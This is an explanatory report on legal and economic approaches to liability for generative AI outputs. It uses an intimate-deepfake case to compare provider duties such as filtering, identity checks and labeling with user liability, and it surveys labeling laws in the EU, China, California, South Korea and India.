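# Provider Duties and User Liability for the Outputs of Generative AI Models

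## Who can be made responsible for what a generative model produces?

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from large collections of text, pictures or recordings to produce new ones on request. Most of what people ask for is lawful, but some outputs are unlawful, such as a defamatory article, a cloned voice for a fraudulent phone call, or a sexual image of someone who never agreed to it. A model cannot pay damages or go to prison, so lawmakers have to decide which people and companies are responsible for such outputs. They can put duties on the provider, the company or person that develops the model or offers it to others under its own name. They can also punish the user, the person who asked for the output.

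Deployers and distributors also matter. A deployer is a business or professional that uses a provider's model in its own product or work. A distributor, such as a social network or an app store, spreads outputs or tools that others made. One company can hold several of these roles, and statutes use the terms differently. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, so a newspaper that generates an illustration is a deployer but a teenager who does the same at home is not. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call this vocabulary unhelpful because it has no separate name for intermediary firms that adapt a model for a particular use.

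### One image, from model to victim

An intimate deepfake is a realistic AI-made sexual image or video of a real person, made without that person's consent. Suppose a sixteen-year-old boy copies a classmate's photograph from her social media page and uploads it to a "nudify" app, which replaces her clothes with an invented naked body. He then posts the result on a social network. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) describes similar incidents at schools in New Jersey and Seattle. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a count of about 600 affected pupils in nearly 90 schools worldwide.

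The picture depends first on the developer that trained the underlying model. Developers know their model's limits and typical failures but, as Reed and colleagues point out, they do not know how people will use it. They can keep sexual images out of the training data and train the model to refuse, but neither step is fully reliable. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce child abuse material after sexual images had been removed from the training data. Developers range from some of the richest companies in the world to volunteers who publish code for free. Victims often could not tell which developer to blame, because nudify sites do not name the model they use. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 such services built on openly available models.

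The company behind the app knows far more. It is a deployer of the developer's model and the provider of its own product, which it built to undress people. It could prevent the picture by switching the feature off. Some of these businesses earn well. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $36 million for the nudify trade, and a separate finding that about a hundred listings in Apple's and Google's app stores brought in $117 million from 705 million downloads. The second figure is probably larger because it includes apps that also have other uses.

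Enforcing the law against such companies is harder. Deepfake Watch describes a three-month investigation by the journalist Adrija Bose and the civic-technology group Tattle, which traced the trade through Western model repositories, Chinese software and European servers. An amendment to the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has banned these systems in the EU since 2 December 2026. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day later, though one day is too short to judge enforcement. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two applies. A site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most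 €70,000.

The boy knows who the girl is, that she did not agree, and what he means to do with the picture. He could prevent all the harm by not using the app, but he cannot compensate her for it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues call pursuing individual users "an exercise in futility" because most are out of reach, nearly impossible to identify, or judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm they cause. The point about identification seems too strong for schools, where there are few suspects; the article's own footnotes record arrests of pupils in Florida and expulsions in Beverly Hills. The users' lack of money is a harder problem to overcome.

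A social network's staff see the finished picture but not how it was made. Until someone reports the post, they may have no way to tell whether the girl consented or whether the body is hers. The network can then stop the spread, but other people may already have saved the image. The network usually has ample money. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law signed in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported intimate image.

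Companies less directly involved in making an image sometimes have more power over it. Ding and colleagues report an audit of 85 nudify websites in which Amazon and Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62, and Google's sign-in service worked on 53. MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a critical supplier, which the site did not name, withdrew its service.

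The girl is at the end of the chain. Reed and colleagues would call her the recipient, someone who experiences the AI's action without any part in producing it. She can do almost nothing to prevent the harm, and she bears all of it if nobody else pays. Some schools in Australia and South Korea have offered to take pupils' photographs out of the yearbook, which moves the burden of prevention onto the people at risk.

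Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party knows the whole chain, and that placing every duty on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They are mainly concerned with firms whose AI systems do something nobody wanted. An intimate deepfake differs because the output is exactly what the user requested. Here the person most to blame is the least able to pay, while the companies with the money and the technical means know less about the particular victim. Economic arguments for placing the duty on one party start from this mismatch.

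### Two approaches and three duties

A provider-side duty legally requires the provider to act before harm occurs. User-side liability means that the person who made or spread an unlawful output can be punished or made to pay damages. Of the many provider-side duties, this comparison covers labeling, identity verification and filtering. Each would have changed the boy's case in a different way.

Content can be marked as AI-made with a visible label, which is a notice people can see or hear, or an embedded label, which is a machine-readable mark in the file or in the content itself. Labels help most where the harm comes from deception, as with a faked speech by a candidate. They would have done little for the girl. According to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, the output of nudify tools often already carries a watermark or the words "AI-generated". Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues observe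 that such images can injure their victims even when hardly anyone believes them.

Identity verification means checking who a user is, or how old, before giving access. An age check might have kept the boy out of the app. A check of his name would have left a record for the police or a claimant's lawyer, though it would not have prevented the picture. So a duty on the provider can make user liability workable, but other users lose some anonymity.

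Filtering blocks requests or outputs that a provider's rules or classifiers (programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden) flag as unlawful or dangerous. It is the only one of these duties that could have prevented the image outright. It can also block lawful requests, and determined users look for ways around it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues accept that some will succeed. They want models to leave a trace of who made a sexual deepfake and to refuse to make one of an identifiable person. They expect this "friction" to deter the large majority who act on impulse, but offer no measurements to support that prediction.

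The AI Act now contains versions of two of these duties. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, and they must keep their systems from producing intimate deepfakes. According to Jarovsky, the deepfake ban covers any system made to produce such images, such as a dedicated nudify app, and any other system for which they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The maker of a general image generator therefore has to filter. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

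### Who bears the burden, and when

It is easy to assume that rules for providers apply before harm and rules for users after it. These are separate questions. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, distinguish *ex ante* obligations, which aim to prevent harm, from *ex post* liability, which compensates for harm that has happened, and they note that EU plans for AI contained both. All four combinations exist:

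- **Provider, before harm:** the EU's marking rule. A regulator can fine a provider for unmarked outputs without showing that they hurt anyone.
- **Provider, after harm:** a victim's lawsuit claiming that the model's design was defective.
- **User, before harm:** China's requirement that people declare AI-made content when they post it.
- **User, after harm:** prosecution of the boy for posting the picture.

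Two American state laws both target the makers of the tools, but liability begins at different points. Tennessee made it an offense to produce technology designed for creating such material. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the provider or developer of image-generation technology if it lacked reasonable safeguards and someone has used it to make a deepfake. Ding and colleagues point out that a nudify app nobody had yet used could fall under the Tennessee law but not the Arkansas one.

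When a rule applies after harm has occurred, the result depends on the kind of liability. Under fault liability, people pay only if they intended the harm or failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay for harm they caused, however careful they were. Secondary liability falls on someone who helped with another person's wrong or failed to prevent it, and it often depends on what they knew.

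The boy's case is one of plain fault. The app company might be secondarily liable for his wrong or directly liable for its own. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues favor the latter, through the law of defective products. This is stricter than ordinary fault because the claimant has to show that the product was defective, for instance because it lacked a basic safeguard, but how the defect arose matters less. They argue that the company can be liable even though the user's free choice comes between it and the harm, just as someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is liable when a child fires it. The comparison suits an app with no safeguards, but it fits less well where a user has worked hard to defeat reasonable ones.

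### Carrying content and composing it

The social network's protection in the example dates from the early commercial internet. In the 1990s, legislators in many countries decided that online services should be liable only once there was an actual breach of law, such as knowingly leaving illegal material up. Kretschmer and colleagues explain that treating a service as the publisher of everything its users wrote looked like a barrier to new technology. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act went further and shielded platforms from most claims over other people's posts.

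The EU's version began in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now in the Digital Services Act of 2022. It conditionally exempts three activities: passing data along ("mere conduit"), keeping temporary copies ("caching") and storing what users upload ("hosting"). A host keeps its exemption as long as it does not know of the illegal content and removes it promptly on finding out. Ershad Tavanadoost's *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) traces these exemptions to the idea of a service whose role is technical, automatic and passive. Someone else had created the content and could be held responsible for it.

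A nudify app does not fit this description, because the boy supplied a photograph of a clothed girl and the model produced the naked body. Ershad Tavanadoost places generative services between intermediary and author, and proposes a new legal category, "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries". Removal on notice also works poorly for these services. A host can delete a picture from a known address, but a model makes a new picture for each request, so the remedy has to be a change to the model or the filters around it. Providers can reply that the user still chose the victim and the act, as with photo-editing software. That argument is weak for an app that only undresses people and stronger for a general chatbot. One service can also combine the two roles. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has posted images it generated directly into comment threads on the social network X.

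### Where five legal systems put the weight

The United States leans toward punishing users. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found only five that explicitly target technology companies, though Minnesota then passed a law against nudification services in May 2026. China leans toward regulating providers and gives them detailed duties. Both countries, like the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, place burdens on more than one party. The table lists the main burdens, using intimate deepfakes as the example where the rules depend on the type of content.

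| | Provider | User | Distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Label outputs, verify identity, filter unlawful content | Declare AI-made content when posting; penalties for unlawful posts | Check for labels and flag suspected AI content |
| **European Union** | Mark outputs; prevent intimate deepfakes | National criminal law; deployers must disclose deepfakes | Act on notices of illegal content |
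| **United States** | Duties in a few states; lawsuits over design | Federal and state offenses for sharing intimate deepfakes | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours |
| **United Kingdom** | Safety duties if the tool is part of a regulated online service | Offenses of creating, requesting or sharing intimate deepfakes | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content |
| **South Korea** | Disclose that content is AI-made | Offenses of making, sharing, possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes | Remove illegal sexual images; larger services must also screen for them |

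## What does the economics of liability say about who should bear the duty?

Economists who study accident law look for the rule that minimizes the total cost to society, counting the harm itself, what people spend or give up to prevent it, and the cost of running the legal system. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, and no official has to work out the right precaution.

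For intimate deepfakes, the user looks like the cheapest avoider. The boy in the school example would have lost nothing the law has reason to protect if he had not used the nudify app, whereas a provider has to build a filter, run it on every request and turn away some honest customers. For accidental copying, the provider is the cheaper avoider. An advertising agency that asks for a cartoon fox usually cannot tell whether the result closely resembles a drawing in the training data, while the provider at least has the data.

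A party that could prevent harm cheaply will do so only if the prospect of paying for the harm affects its decisions, and many users have little reason to worry about having to pay.

### A filter and a fine

As an illustration, suppose an image service receives 10 million requests a month. Of these, 1,000 would produce unlawful images, each doing €5,000 of harm, or €5 million in all. A filter that costs €500,000 a month stops 90% of the unlawful images. It also wrongly refuses 0.1% of lawful requests, and each wrong refusal costs a user €5 in lost time or use.

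The filter prevents €4.5 million of harm. Its roughly 10,000 wrong refusals cost €50,000, so society gains about €3.95 million a month. More generally, if the filter stops a share *s* of the unlawful images and refuses a share *w* of the lawful requests, the monthly gain in euros is roughly

5,000,000 × *s* − 500,000 − 50,000,000 × *w*

If the filter refuses 0.1% of lawful requests (*w*), it pays for itself once it stops 11% of the unlawful images (*s*). If it stops 90% of the unlawful images, it can refuse up to 8% of lawful requests and still break even.

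Now suppose the law relies on users instead, and the police catch 1% of offenders. If each offender they catch pays €5,000 for the harm, a person deciding whether to make an image faces an average cost of €50. To raise that average to the full €5,000, the fine would have to be €500,000, more than most users can pay.

### Users and companies that cannot pay

Raising the fine further does not help, as the economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because there is nothing more to lose. An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), combines this limit with the chance of escaping a lawsuit. Each party chooses the level of care *x* that minimizes

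*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *x* is also the cost of the care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of causing harm, *q* is the chance that a lawsuit follows, *h* is the amount owed and *y* is everything the party owns. A user with €20,000 in savings and a 1% chance of facing the €500,000 fine expects to lose €200, which is 4% of the €5,000 they would expect to lose if they could pay the fine in full.

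Providers can be judgment-proof too, and Shavell proves that a fault rule induces proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. Suppose the company behind the image service has assets of €600,000. Under strict liability it owes €5 million a month if it does not filter. If it does, it spends €500,000 on the filter and still owes €500,000 for the images that get through. It loses everything either way, so it has no financial reason to install the filter. Under a fault rule that requires only a filter of this quality, it spends €500,000, owes nothing and keeps €100,000. However, nobody then compensates the victims of the remaining 100 images, and the company has too little reason to consider whether it should offer the service at all.

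Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, though Shavell notes that it is expensive for society. A sentence would also have to be very long to make up for a 1% chance of being caught, and few people would accept such a sentence for a sixteen-year-old.

Compulsory liability insurance, another remedy, improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. An insurer could test a provider's filter and set the premium accordingly, but it could hardly monitor what millions of users type. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, points out that such requirements may also keep people with few assets out of an activity altogether. Here, they could exclude students and volunteers who publish models for free.

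The law can also hold someone else liable if they have money and some control over the wrongdoer, as it sometimes does with employers and parents. A large provider has the money, but it is less clear how much control it has.

### When should a gatekeeper pay?

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should impose liability on parties who are not "the primary authors or beneficiaries of misconduct" but might be able to prevent it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical cases. Kraakman sets four conditions. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must fail to deter it. Second, the potential gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to stop it. Third, they must be able to stop it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or who else they could turn to. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeepers to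 detect it at a reasonable cost.

The image service meets the condition on penalties, since users expect to lose only €200, and the condition on cost, since the filter costs little compared with the harm. Private incentives differ between companies. A well-known brand may filter without any legal duty because scandals drive away customers and advertisers. A nudify app earns its money from the misconduct, so under Kraakman's definition it is a beneficiary rather than a gatekeeper, and the case for punishing it does not depend on these conditions.

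Reliability is the hardest condition to meet, because a user whom one service refuses can try another. If half of the 900 blocked users get the same picture elsewhere, the filter prevents only €2.25 million of harm and the net gain falls to €1.7 million. If about 88% do, the gain disappears. A duty on all the easily available services therefore achieves much more than a duty on a single provider, which may achieve little.

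*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses an alternative to requiring refusal. Under a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels, inspired by money-laundering rules, gatekeepers would report suspected wrongdoing by their clients but would not have to stop it. If reports from providers raised the chance of catching an offender from 1% to 20%, the fine in the example could fall from €500,000 to €25,000. However, the user would still receive the picture, and honest users whose requests looked suspicious would lose some privacy.

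### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards?

Once lawmakers have settled on the provider, they still have to choose between regulating it in advance and letting victims sue it. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that bear on this choice:

- **Knowledge.** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party that might cause harm, so it works better when that party knows more about the risk than the authorities do.
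- **Ability to pay.** Damages deter too little when the harm exceeds the party's assets, which favors regulation.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation is also better when victims are unlikely to sue, for example because they cannot trace the harm to anyone.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, since courts deal only with cases in which harm has occurred while a regulator has to supervise everybody.

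Sarel, in *Restraining ChatGPT*, applies these factors to the company behind the chatbot and concludes that three of the four tend to support liability. Knowledge favors liability because developers probably know more than regulators about the available precautions. Administrative cost does too, because developers can escape national rules by moving their servers. Ability to pay also favors liability if the developer is rich. The chance of a lawsuit favors regulation, because false information can do a little harm to each of many people and the system may have changed by the time anyone sues.

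Shavell's analysis favors regulation when a defendant can't pay damages or is hard to find. That describes a nudify site with few assets and an anonymous owner, but not OpenAI, which is rich and easy to find. However, an owner who can hide from claimants can often hide from regulators too.

For users, the factors conflict. Users know best what they intend to do with a picture, which favors liability. Their small assets and the low chance of catching them favor regulation in advance, but no authority can supervise millions of users. In practice, regulating them in advance means regulating them through the provider, with a filter or an identity check.

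### When user liability is the better choice

Three changes to the example reverse its result. The first row of the table repeats the original case, and each later row changes one assumption.

| Case | Unlawful images prevented | Lawful requests refused | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 90% | 0.1% | €3.95 million |
| Poor filter | 50% | 5% | −€0.5 million |
| Harm depends on context | 90% | 9% | −€0.5 million |
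| No filter, offenders easy to trace | 90% | none | €4.3 million |

The poor filter fails because lawful requests outnumber unlawful ones by about 10,000 to one, so even small errors affecting honest users soon do more harm than the filter prevents. Only measurement can show whether real filters come close to the 0.1% in the original case.

Missing context is a more fundamental obstacle, because better software may not supply it. A classifier can recognize a request for a letter accusing a neighbor of theft, but only the user may know whether the neighbor stole anything. If every unlawful request has 1,000 lawful ones that look identical to the filter, as assumed in the table, stopping 900 unlawful outputs means refusing 900,000 lawful ones, at a cost of €4.5 million. That alone cancels the benefit, even before counting the cost of the filter. By contrast, a provider can refuse all requests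 for sexual images of real people, because few users have a lawful need for them, although some consenting adults lose out.

The last row assumes that the police can trace 80% of offenders, perhaps because every account has a verified name. A fine of €6,250 is then enough to match the harm, and many adults could pay that. If this deters 90% of the unlawful requests and investigating the other 100 costs €2,000 each, the total cost is €200,000, against €550,000 for the filter and its mistakes. The fines are not a cost to society, since they only move money from one party to another. Identity checks would cancel this saving if they cost more than 3.5 cents per request, and impulsive teenagers may not respond to a fine as the calculation assumes.

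### When both can take care

Often both the user and the provider can help prevent harm. Making the provider pay all the damages removes a reason for users who have money to avoid causing harm, while making the user pay them all removes the provider's reason to filter. Splitting the damages does not solve the problem. Suppose each additional harmful image causes €5,000 of harm and a better filter would prevent such images at a cost of €3,000 each. The filter is worth buying, but a provider that owes only half the damages saves €2,500 per image and will not buy it.

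A fault rule does better because each side can face the full consequences of its own carelessness. If the provider had no reasonable filter, it pays the whole €5,000; otherwise the user does. The state can also fine the provider for the missing filter and punish the user separately, since one penalty doesn't reduce the other.

Shavell's 1983 model gives a further reason for combining regulation with liability. It assumes that a regulator cannot tell how much risk each party creates, so it must set one standard for all. Parties with above-average risks then take too little care. If they are also liable for harm, they have a reason to go beyond the standard, and the regulator can set it lower for everyone. The combination is best when liability works only partly. Regulation alone does just as well if very low assets or a very small chance of a lawsuit make liability almost useless. Liability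 alone is enough when neither assets nor the chance of a lawsuit is a problem.

In that model both burdens fall on the same party, but the example suggests that similar reasoning applies when they fall on different ones. If penalties for users deter half of the unlawful requests, adding the filter still yields a net gain of €1.7 million. If they deter 90%, only 100 unlawful requests remain, and the filter costs €550,000 to prevent €450,000 of harm. The filter breaks even at about 120 remaining unlawful requests a month. Exposing both parties to liability therefore makes sense when neither measure works well alone, which seems the more realistic assumption for intimate deepfakes. Where one output could cause catastrophic harm, even the richest provider may be unable to pay, so damages are a weak deterrent for both parties.

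### Providers may refuse too much

The most common economic objection to provider liability is that the provider pays for harmful outputs but does not bear the full cost of refusing lawful ones. Suppose the image service could tighten its filter for free. The tighter filter would stop 95% of unlawful images, preventing 50 more a month, but it would refuse 1% of lawful requests instead of 0.1%. Society would be better off with the looser filter, because the additional 90,000 wrong refusals would cost users €450,000 while the harm prevented would be only €250,000.

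If a provider is liable for every unlawful image and earns ten cents per request, it will instead choose the stricter filter, which costs it €9,000 in sales but saves it €250,000 in damages. Competition can limit this incentive to some extent. If every tenth wrong refusal led someone to cancel a €20 monthly subscription, the provider would lose €180,000 in the first month. This is still less than it saves, but the losses would exceed the savings after a few more months. The incentive to refuse too much should therefore be weakest for services whose customers pay well and can easily leave, and strongest for requests that bring in little money, such as political satire, even if they matter a lot to the person asking or to the public.

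Lawmakers can reduce a provider's incentive to refuse too many requests by limiting its liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that, for activities worth more to society than to the firms that carry them out, compliance with a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. If compliance ruled out liability, a provider with an approved filter would have no reason to refuse more than the standard requires. Sarel points out that it would also have little reason to prevent more harm, even if it could do so at low cost.

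Another possibility is to charge the provider for wrong refusals. At €5 per refusal, tightening the filter would cost the provider €450,000, so it would leave the filter as it was. But someone has to establish which refusals were wrong, and users who can rephrase a request have little reason to complain.

### Does this excuse deliberate wrongdoers?

Another objection is that it seems unjust for a company to pay for what the boy did on purpose. Honest customers would also bear his share of the cost. Spread over 10 million requests, the €500,000 filter costs five cents per request, to stop something attempted in one request in 10,000. Calabresi wrote that accident law must first be just, and only then reduce costs.

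The objection is strong against a law that replaces the user's liability with the provider's, but much weaker against one that adds a duty for the provider, since a fine for a missing filter need not shorten the boy's sentence or cancel the damages he owes. Police and prosecutors may still lose interest in individual offenders once a company has paid. Letting the provider recover its money from the user helps little, because a user who could not pay the victim cannot pay the provider either.

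### Copying that users cannot see

Copyright infringement is generally a matter of strict liability, so users can break the law without knowing it. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, argues that this can be unjust when a generative model is involved, because users have no feasible general way to tell whether an output copies a protected work. Punishing users cannot make them avoid infringement that is beyond their control. A careful business can still search for similar pictures before publishing a generated picture, but the search will not find everything.

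Cohen separates careful users from others by imagining a "clean room", in which the user works with a model trained without the copied work or anything derived from it. A user is blameless if they would be very unlikely to produce a close copy there. Someone who types in half of a poem and asks the model to finish it might fail this test, while someone who asks for an original poem about the sea should pass.

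Cohen then proves that a provider can protect blameless users if it meets two conditions. It must train the model with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single training item has much influence on the result. It must also use "golden" training data, in which no more than one item derives from any given copyrighted work. The user's real risk of copying is then at most about *e*^ε × *N* times their risk in the clean room, where *N* is the number of copyrighted works the data give access to and ε measures how much influence a single item can have.

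This guarantee is weak for large datasets. With ε at 5 and 200,000 works, the multiplier is about 30 million. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could keep the clean-room risk between one in a million and one in a billion. If it is one in a billion, the real risk is at most about 3%, but if it is one in a million, the formula's upper limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

Under Cohen's proposed rule, the provider indemnifies the user, meaning that it pays in the user's place, if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides can examine the data, and a court can decide whether it does. Many providers already offer to cover their customers' copyright liability, but with conditions. OpenAI's terms, for example, exclude outputs that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products. To apply such terms, a court might have to reconstruct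 how the customer made the work. Cohen's rule avoids this and gives the provider a reason to clean the data, which only the provider can do.

The rule also has practical limits, which Cohen acknowledges. A golden dataset of tens of thousands of items seems feasible but expensive, while one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is "hopeless". The rule therefore suits smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model with licensed pictures. It ignores the user's conduct because nobody, not even the user, can check whether the user was blameless. As a result, someone who deliberately asks for a copy of a famous drawing would be covered if the drawing appeared many times in the data, and famous works are the most likely to appear many times. An exception for users who ask for a particular work by name would deal with the clearest cases, but courts would then have to examine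 the user's prompts again.

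## What must providers do to label outputs, and do the labels survive?

Labeling is the easiest provider-side duty to justify on cost, because it costs little per file and doesn't block honest customers, as filters sometimes do. The EU, China, California, South Korea and India now have detailed labeling rules. A label helps only if it is still attached when someone sees the content and it changes what that person believes or does.

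### The European Union: providers mark, deployers disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format. Deployers must tell the audience when they publish a deepfake, which here means any AI-made image, recording or video of existing people, places or events that would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking.

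The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples of what needs a mark. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Standard editing and changes that don't alter the substance need no mark, so removing red-eye, blurring a face and colorizing an old photograph are exempt. Translations are also exempt, but replacing a face or summarizing a text requires a mark. The duty excludes source code, short captions and some technical documents that stay within a company. It applies to free and open-source systems.

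Since people cannot see an embedded mark, providers must also make a detector available. The Act requires that people receive the information no later than their first exposure to the content. For embedded marks, the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens the detector. The mark therefore does not inform viewers who have no suspicions and never check.

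The deployer's visible label would reach that viewer, but private individuals do not have to add one. The Commission's examples of exempt personal use include making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. The social network is not a deployer either. The Commission only encourages it to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, although the largest platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks such as disinformation. So if a private person posts a faked video of a politician, the AI Act requires the provider to embed a mark but does not require anyone to show viewers a label.

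Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two is the maximum. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could owe up to €30,000.

### The EU's code of practice

The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but leaves the choice of technique open. A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, is more specific. As the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains, its drafters concluded that no single technique can meet all four requirements for content that might circulate online. Signatories must therefore apply at least two layers of marking to most content, namely digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Another law firm, PLMJ,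 notes that providers may add fingerprinting (keeping a compact description of each output to compare with files found later) or logging, but that neither is enough on its own.

The code also covers marks that other companies have added. According to the media standards body IPTC (2026), when a user feeds marked content into a signatory's system, the signatory must keep the existing metadata where feasible. Its terms must also forbid users from deliberately removing that metadata.

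The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories to the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor the image company Midjourney appears on its list. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way, and the Commission expects them to compare their measures with those in the code. It also expects that they will face more requests for information.

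### China: users and platforms must label too

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes. Under Article 5, providers must state in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic and include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. The article encourages watermarks but does not require them. Article 4 also requires a label that people can see or hear on the kinds of output most likely to mislead the public, such as imitated voices, generated faces and realistic scenes. Under a mandatory national standard, the lettering on a picture must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shorter side. The standard also lets providers label audio with a spoken notice or the Morse code rhythm for "AI" (short-long, short-short).

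Article 9 lets a user, such as a film studio, ask for output without the visible label, though the embedded label stays in the file. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labeling the content and for how it is used. The provider must also keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months, so the authorities can consult them if the user fails to label it.

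Article 10 of China's Measures requires anyone who posts AI-made content to declare it, including private individuals, who are exempt in the EU. It also forbids people to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so. Platforms must check uploads and tell viewers when the metadata identify a file as AI-made. If there are no such metadata but the user declares the content AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If there is neither but the platform detects traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-made. The Measures set no fines of their own, and regulators punish violations under other laws.

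### California drops the visible label

California's AI Transparency Act became operative on 2 August 2026, and the legislature rewrote it within two months. The original version required providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users to offer a free detection tool, embed a label in every output and let users add a visible one. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that these duties covered images, video and audio but not text.

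Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, an amending bill, became law on 30 September and took effect at once. The law removes the million-user threshold, so even a small developer has duties if people in California can use its system. It also ends the requirement to offer a visible label. Providers must still embed a label that gives their name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. This label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Changes such as cropping and resizing do not trigger the duty, and systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

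Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, argued in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) that visible labels lead people to assume unlabeled content is genuine and labeled content is dubious, whether or not that is true. He also wanted embedded labels to follow common standards because platforms could not read them otherwise.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) makes platforms with more than two million monthly users responsible for informing viewers from January 2027. They must look for standard provenance data (data about where a file came from and how it has changed), show users what they find, and not knowingly remove the data. Sites that offer models for download will have a separate duty from the same date. From 2028, new cameras and phones must embed labels in authentic recordings by default, so that viewers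 can also identify some real content.

The bill set the penalty at $5,000 per violation and counted each day as a separate violation. A violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. That could ruin a start-up whose EU fine would be capped at €30,000, but it is trivial for a company that could owe €300 million in the EU.

SB 1000 also covers businesses that license a provider's system. If a provider knows that a licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and if it reports doing neither, the provider must inform the state's attorney general. However, providers have no duty to monitor licensees, so a business that disables the marks may go unnoticed.

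The Act does not require ordinary users to label what they post. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), other legislation signed the same day prohibits deleting digital watermarks.

### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires AI businesses to tell users in advance that a service relies on generative AI and to label its outputs. If an output is hard to tell from reality, people must be able to recognize the label. For other outputs, a machine-readable mark can be enough. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The Act does not require people who merely use AI tools to label outputs.

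India's rules for online intermediaries, as amended in February 2026, require services that let people create realistic synthetic audio, images or video to label that content prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata or an identifier. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. A platform that knowingly allows unlabeled synthetic content can lose its immunity for what users post, which may deter it more than a fine would.

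| | Who must act | Media | Type of label | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Providers and deployers | Audio, images, video, text | Embedded by providers; visible by deployers for deepfakes and some text | Standard editing; private users | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| **China** | Providers, people who post, platforms, app stores | Text, audio, images, video, virtual scenes | Embedded; also visible if likely to mislead | Visible label, at the user's request | Under other laws |
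| **California** | Providers; large platforms from 2027 | Audio, images, video | Embedded | Minor changes; video games; assistive technology until 2029 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| **South Korea** | AI businesses | All generative outputs | Visible if realistic; otherwise machine-readable is allowed | People who only use the tools | Up to 30 million won |
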